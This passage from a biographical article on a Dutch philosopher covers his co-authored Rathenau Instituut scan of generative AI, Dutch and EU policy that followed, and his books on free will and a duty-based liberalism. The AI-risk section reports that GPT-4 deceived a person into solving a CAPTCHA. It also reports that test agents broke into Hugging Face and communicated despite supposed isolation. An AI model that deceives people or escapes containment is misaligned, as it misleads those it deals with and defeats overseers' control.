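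Kool spoke for the project in *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, the Rathenau Instituut article that accompanied the scan. She argued that politicians had to act at once, but that new policy takes time to work. Until then, she said, all citizens and organisations had to ask themselves whether they could use generative AI responsibly.

This advice is milder than the headline because it leaves the decision to the user. The scan mentions firmer positions, such as UNESCO's call to keep generative AI out of education for children under 13, but does not propose a general pause. The advice is hard to follow because a school or a small business would have to judge risks that, by the institute's own account, the developers do not fully understand. The authors' answer is "technological citizenship", in which people learn what the technology can do, how to handle its risks and how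 to take part in decisions about it, but this also takes time.

Kool's statement and the jointly written scan are poor evidence of Hamer's personal opinion of AI. Speakers Academy, an agency that offers him as a lecturer, mentions discrimination, inequality and climate change in its introduction to him.

### Whether AI threatens human survival

The scan has a short box on artificial general intelligence, systems that do so many tasks so well that they can act very autonomously. Some experts and technology companies fear that such a system would pursue goals its developers never intended, on a scale that endangers humanity. Others consider this speculative and a distraction from existing harms such as disinformation and bias. The Rathenau Instituut takes neither side, but observes that generative AI systems are no longer narrow and that their effects on society will grow in any case.

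The study does give one reason for the fear. In a test, GPT-4 got a person to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots by pretending to have a visual impairment. But none of the five policy options deals specifically with a threat to survival. Taking a product off the market, which works for a biased chatbot, would do little against a system that people could no longer control.

Other Dutch commentators were more willing to take a side. In HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023), Marleen Stikker, the director of the research institute Waag, said it was nonsense that AI would soon lead a life of its own. *In De Greep Van AI* (2024), a report by the think tank HCSS, called the existential worries not entirely unfounded in the long term, but for the moment mostly a distraction from the many small effects of AI that add up. The report also described AI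 as evolution rather than revolution in many cases, whereas the scan describes generative AI as a breakthrough in language tasks. The complaint about distraction is about where politicians should direct their attention, so it can be correct even if the danger is real.

The dispute became sharper in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September a letter to Vrij Nederland objected to television talk of a 10% chance that AI will exterminate humanity. The writers could find no justification for the figure. They argued that such an incident does not imply that an AI is trying to escape as an independent being, and that agents depend on network connections and software that people can control. They are right that one break-in cannot yield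 a probability of extinction. But the agents had communicated even though OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them, so people can fail to control a connection even when control is possible. In *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026), published a month later, HP/De Tijd was still asking two technology experts whether the doom scenario was realistic.

### Policy after the scan

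The Dutch government published its own vision of generative AI on 18 January 2024, six weeks after the scan, with the Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024). Parliament's digital affairs committee, to which the institute had recommended the scan, sent questions in February. It received answers at the end of June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024).

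A government-wide position followed in April 2025. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Overheidsbreed standpunt generatieve AI* explains that the position applies to all generative AI that public bodies use or have others use for them, and that each body remains responsible for using data safely even when it contracts the work out. This is close to Kool's view that each organisation must answer for its own use.

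In *De opmars van manipulatie en hyperpersonalisatie* (2025), the Rathenau Instituut told parliament that existing and planned policy would still not be enough to protect fundamental rights from generative AI and related technologies. It also returned to the scan's worries about science and, according to DUB's *We need guidelines*, warned that tools such as ChatGPT put integrity, independence and reliability under pressure.

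The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Providers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model, so the scan's first option now formally exists for general-purpose models. In the final act, the fundamental rights assessment that Parliament proposed applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services.

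Later events have supported the doubt about open norms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers needed were not ready.

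## Books, public writing and present role

In 2021, Hamer published his first book, the 176-page *Waarom schurken pech hebben en helden geluk* ("Why villains have bad luck and heroes good luck"). He argues that free will as most people imagine it does not exist and that believing in it makes society less just.

### Two kinds of free will

Hamer distinguishes libertarian from reflective free will, according to *Waarom schurken pech hebben en helden geluk*, a summary by Letterenfonds, the Dutch foundation for literature. Libertarian free will, which is unrelated to the political movement, is the absolute ability to have chosen otherwise in exactly the same situation, with the same brain and the same past. Reflective free will is the more modest ability to think about what to do and act on the decision, though circumstances always limit and determine the choice.

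Hamer denies that people have libertarian free will, the ability to act differently in exactly the same situation, because they are products of their genes, their history and their surroundings. Suppose a man finds a wallet with €200 in it, thinks of the owner and then of his overdue rent, and keeps the money. He has reflective free will, because he considered his reasons and acted on them. If he also had libertarian free will, he could have handed in the wallet even with every thought and brain cell exactly the same.

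Evidence from biology and neurology can't establish this on its own. A believer in libertarian free will can accept that genes and upbringing push people in certain directions and still maintain that people make the final choice. Philosophers who deny this kind of free will therefore usually ask where that choice would come from. The man kept the money because his rent worried him more than a stranger's loss. Perhaps he made himself into that sort of person, but he did so with the character he already had, which goes back to a childhood in which he chose neither his parents nor his brain. Chance doesn't help either, since a random event in his brain wouldn't be his doing. Hamer seems to rely on this kind of reasoning. The newspaper Financieele Dagblad, in a comment reprinted in Letterenfonds' *What Freedom Asks of You*, wrote that he reaches the brain scientists' conclusion through philosophy.

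Thinking still matters. If a woman decides to stop drinking after a bad night and a long talk with her sister, her decision helps cause what happens next. She can change her life, though in Hamer's view she was lucky to have her sister and to be able to listen to her.

Most philosophers today are compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine them. They would say that responsibility requires only reflective free will. The man with the wallet understood what he was doing, nobody forced him, and he would have behaved differently if he had cared more about the owner. It may be bad luck that he became selfish, but he is selfish, and people may hold that against him. To resist this, Hamer needs the further premise that nobody deserves blame for an act unless they are the ultimate source of the character behind it. That premise is hard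 to prove. It is more persuasive when blame leads to ten years in prison than when it leads to an angry remark, because the harsher the treatment, the more it seems to matter that the person could not have turned out differently.

### Punishment and forgiveness

If nobody deserves punishment, the state can no longer justify it as retribution. It can still lock up a dangerous man to protect other people, try to change him, or fine drivers so that others slow down. If the police identify a murderer thirty years after the crime, when he is too ill to hurt anyone, a retributivist still wants him in prison because of what he did. Without desert, the only reason left to imprison him is that letting him off might encourage others, and a judge could doubt that it would.

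An old objection to such views is that desert also protects the innocent. If punishment only has to be useful, a government might convict an innocent man to calm an angry city. Hamer's thesis on fundamental rights suggests an answer: the innocent man has a right to his liberty, whatever the benefit to others. But the guilty man has that right too, and on the views in question he no more deserves to suffer than the innocent man does. A judge who thinks rights can be weighed against other interests can say that the danger the guilty man poses justifies limiting his liberty. This argument works well for protecting the public but less well for deterrence, where the state makes one person suffer to frighten others.

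De Bezige Bij, the publisher of *Why Bad Guys Have Bad Luck*, introduces the book by asking whether people should forgive even a murderer, and makes the answer depend on free will. Taken strictly, Hamer's position leaves nothing to forgive, because it implies that the murderer was not at fault, and forgiving someone normally means giving up resentment over something that was their fault. Hamer can still ask a victim's family to stop hating the murderer, but this is perhaps harder to ask than forgiveness, because it doesn't even grant them that he was to blame.

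The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that people could not keep up such a detached view of everyone they deal with, and that if they did, they would lose gratitude and ordinary friendship along with resentment. The heroes in Hamer's title raise the same problem. If a woman who jumps into a canal to save a child is brave only by luck, it is unclear why the child's parents should thank her. They can be glad she was there, and thanking her may encourage others, but neither is quite what people mean by gratitude.

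### Merit and the millionaire

The publisher also asks whether a millionaire has a right to be rich. In *De meritocratie gewogen*, Prijs (2021) discussed Hamer's answer together with books by two American critics of meritocracy, Michael Sandel and Daniel Markovits. Prijs did research at the Mr. Hans van Mierlo Stichting, the think tank of the social-liberal party D66.

Sandel uses the example of talented footballers, who did nothing to earn their talent and are lucky to live now, since nobody could make a living from football 150 years ago. But he still gives hard-working players some credit for their training. Hamer gives them none, because he considers the capacity to work hard a matter of luck too. Markovits instead objects that meritocracy has turned even the lives of the elite into an exhausting competition. Shorter working hours could in principle solve that problem, but they would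 not answer Hamer's objection.

Hamer concludes that society should give up meritocracy because it is fundamentally unjust. Sandel ends with a plea to value work and citizenship more highly, but Hamer wants to value every human being, including those who produce nothing, to avoid replacing the divide between the highly educated and the rest with one between productive and unproductive people.

Prijs found the case against free will frightening. He asked whether social liberals should throw out meritocracy, and answered "perhaps". He argued that talent may be undeserved, but that it is better for merit to determine a person's position than birth. He credited meritocracy with greater social mobility after the war and with the emancipation of women and minorities. He added that meritocracy leaves no room for discrimination, because a society in which gender or descent decides people's chances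 is by definition not a meritocracy.

These last two points do not fit together well. By that definition, the post-war Netherlands was not a meritocracy, so it is odd to credit meritocracy with what happened there. Prijs could say that the country benefited from moving towards the ideal. A larger problem is that he defends merit as a way of allocating positions, while Hamer attacks it as a reason why people deserve what they get. A hospital can hire the surgeon with the steadiest hands because more of her patients survive, without believing that she deserves credit for her steady hands or that they entitle her to several times a nurse's salary.

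The review therefore does not answer the argument about free will, and Hamer does not seem to have replied to the review. The two men's practical views are not so different. Prijs also wanted to drop the talk of climbing the social ladder, which implies that those at the bottom are losers, and thought equal opportunity worth pursuing because it is just in itself.

In 2022 the book won the Socrates Cup, an annual prize for the best philosophy book in Dutch. The historian Rutger Bregman and the Flemish psychiatrist Dirk De Wachter recommended it, though De Wachter said readers might not always agree with Hamer.

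### A stricter liberalism

Hamer's second book is *Wat vrijheid van je vraagt* ("What freedom asks of you"), subtitled "philosophy for a deadly serious time". Letterenfonds dates it to 2025, while NPO Radio 1's *Waarom vrijheid niet betekent dat je alles kan doen en laten* (2026) dates it to 2026, so it may have come out around the turn of the year.

Hamer grew up in the 1990s, when a long-haul holiday was a status symbol, colleagues told offensive jokes without thinking and few people worried about the meat on their plates. He thinks people are now discovering the harm this carelessness did, just as demagogues are attacking the free society that would have to correct it. He defends liberalism, but objects to the current version, in which people have rights but little is expected of them in return, and they may think and do as they like at home as long as they harm nobody.

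He argues that this liberalism is bound to fail, and takes John Rawls as its main theorist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society without knowing their place in it. He thought they would want equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would accept inequality only where it benefits the worst off. A country's laws and economy must meet demanding standards under these principles, but a citizen who obeys just laws and pays her taxes can otherwise mostly live as she pleases.

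The philosopher G. A. Cohen had already attacked this division of labour. He argued that talented people who refuse to work harder without very high pay themselves create the inequality that is supposedly necessary to help the poor. Hamer's complaint is similar. A defender of Rawls could reply that Rawls also recognised a duty to support just institutions and help bring them about, and expected citizens to have some civic virtues. Hamer is closer to Rawls than his criticism suggests. Rawls wrote in 1971 that even the willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate family and social circumstances, and Hamer says nearly the same about hard work in his first book.

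The English summary calls Hamer's alternative "servile liberalism". This is probably an unfortunate translation of a Dutch word for being of service, since he wants citizens to take on duties, not to be submissive. He draws on Aristotle's virtue ethics and on John Stuart Mill. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of the rule that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, but Mill also held that people can do harm by failing to act, and that society may compel them to testify in court or to do their share in defending the country. He also thought taking part in public affairs teaches people to look beyond their own interests.

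Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, much as they become builders by building, so good laws alone cannot make good citizens. Hamer gave similarly practical advice on the radio, suggesting that people join a political party or help out at their children's primary school.

### Giving up flights and meat

Hamer argues that people who want to keep their fundamental freedoms will have to give up smaller ones, such as commercial flights and eating meat. He says they must also work for equal rights and a fairer distribution of wealth. The reasoning resembles the ranking of goods in his thesis, where a person's claim to a good is stronger the more they need it to live as they have reason to live. By that ranking, protecting a stranger's home from flooding as the climate warms matters much more than a weekend in Barcelona.

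The argument is harder to make in some cases because what matters to a particular person counts in the thesis. For a nurse in Rotterdam whose mother is dying in Paramaribo, a flight is an important freedom. A rule against flying would need exceptions for people like her, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. Meat is an easier case, since few people in a rich country need it to lead the life they have chosen.

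Another difficulty is that one passenger makes almost no difference to the climate. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that someone who takes a pointless Sunday drive does nothing wrong by adding to global warming, because that drive leaves no one worse off. He thought the duty was to get governments to act. Hamer's answer appears to be that people should jointly bear the duties that come with their rights. This makes sense of his advice to join a political party, since a law can cut millions of flights at once. It is less clear what someone should do while no such law exists and others keep flying.

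Hamer blames today's illiberal autocrats on the failure of democratic institutions to enforce fairness. According to Prijs's summary, Sandel argues that technocratic politics and successful people's contempt for the unsuccessful drove voters to populists. If Sandel is right, telling people to give up their holidays and meatballs could drive more voters to populists, especially when the advice comes from someone with a doctorate.

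Hamer seems aware of the danger, because he combines moral ambition for oneself with leniency towards others, which also fits his first book. If nobody deserves blame, a man who flies to Bali every year still has a duty to stop, but others have no reason to despise him for not having stopped yet. They can try to persuade him or vote for a tax on flights.

Critical reviews of the second book are hard to find. Letterenfonds prints praise from Bregman with its listing of the book, but De Bezige Bij uses the same quote for the first book, so it is weak evidence about the second.

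### Newspapers and broadcasts

Hamer regularly wrote essays for the newspapers de Volkskrant and NRC and columns for Trouw, according to an undated Speakers Academy profile that predates his second book. The profile gives no titles or dates for these pieces. He discussed his first book on the television programme *Over Leven*, *Dr Kelder en Co* and the *Rudi and Freddie Show*, a podcast that Bregman co-hosted.

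Utrecht University lists *In Nederland kan het nog*, a Trouw web article of 27 January 2026 about fighting for freedom, among Hamer's media contributions. Its subject matches that of his second book, but it is unclear whether he wrote it or Trouw interviewed him. On 2 July 2026 he talked about the book on NPO Radio 1's night-time science programme.

### From the institute to Utrecht University

Hamer is not on the undated staff list in the Rathenau Instituut's *Our Staff*. The list includes Kool, Hijstek, Van Eeden and Das, the four colleagues with whom he wrote the scan of generative AI. He probably left after the scan came out in December 2023, but there is no public account of when or why.

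According to NPO Radio 1, by July 2026 he was working as a writer and teaching ethics and political philosophy at Utrecht University, where he had earned his doctorate. He may have started there earlier, since the university was already recording his media work in January.
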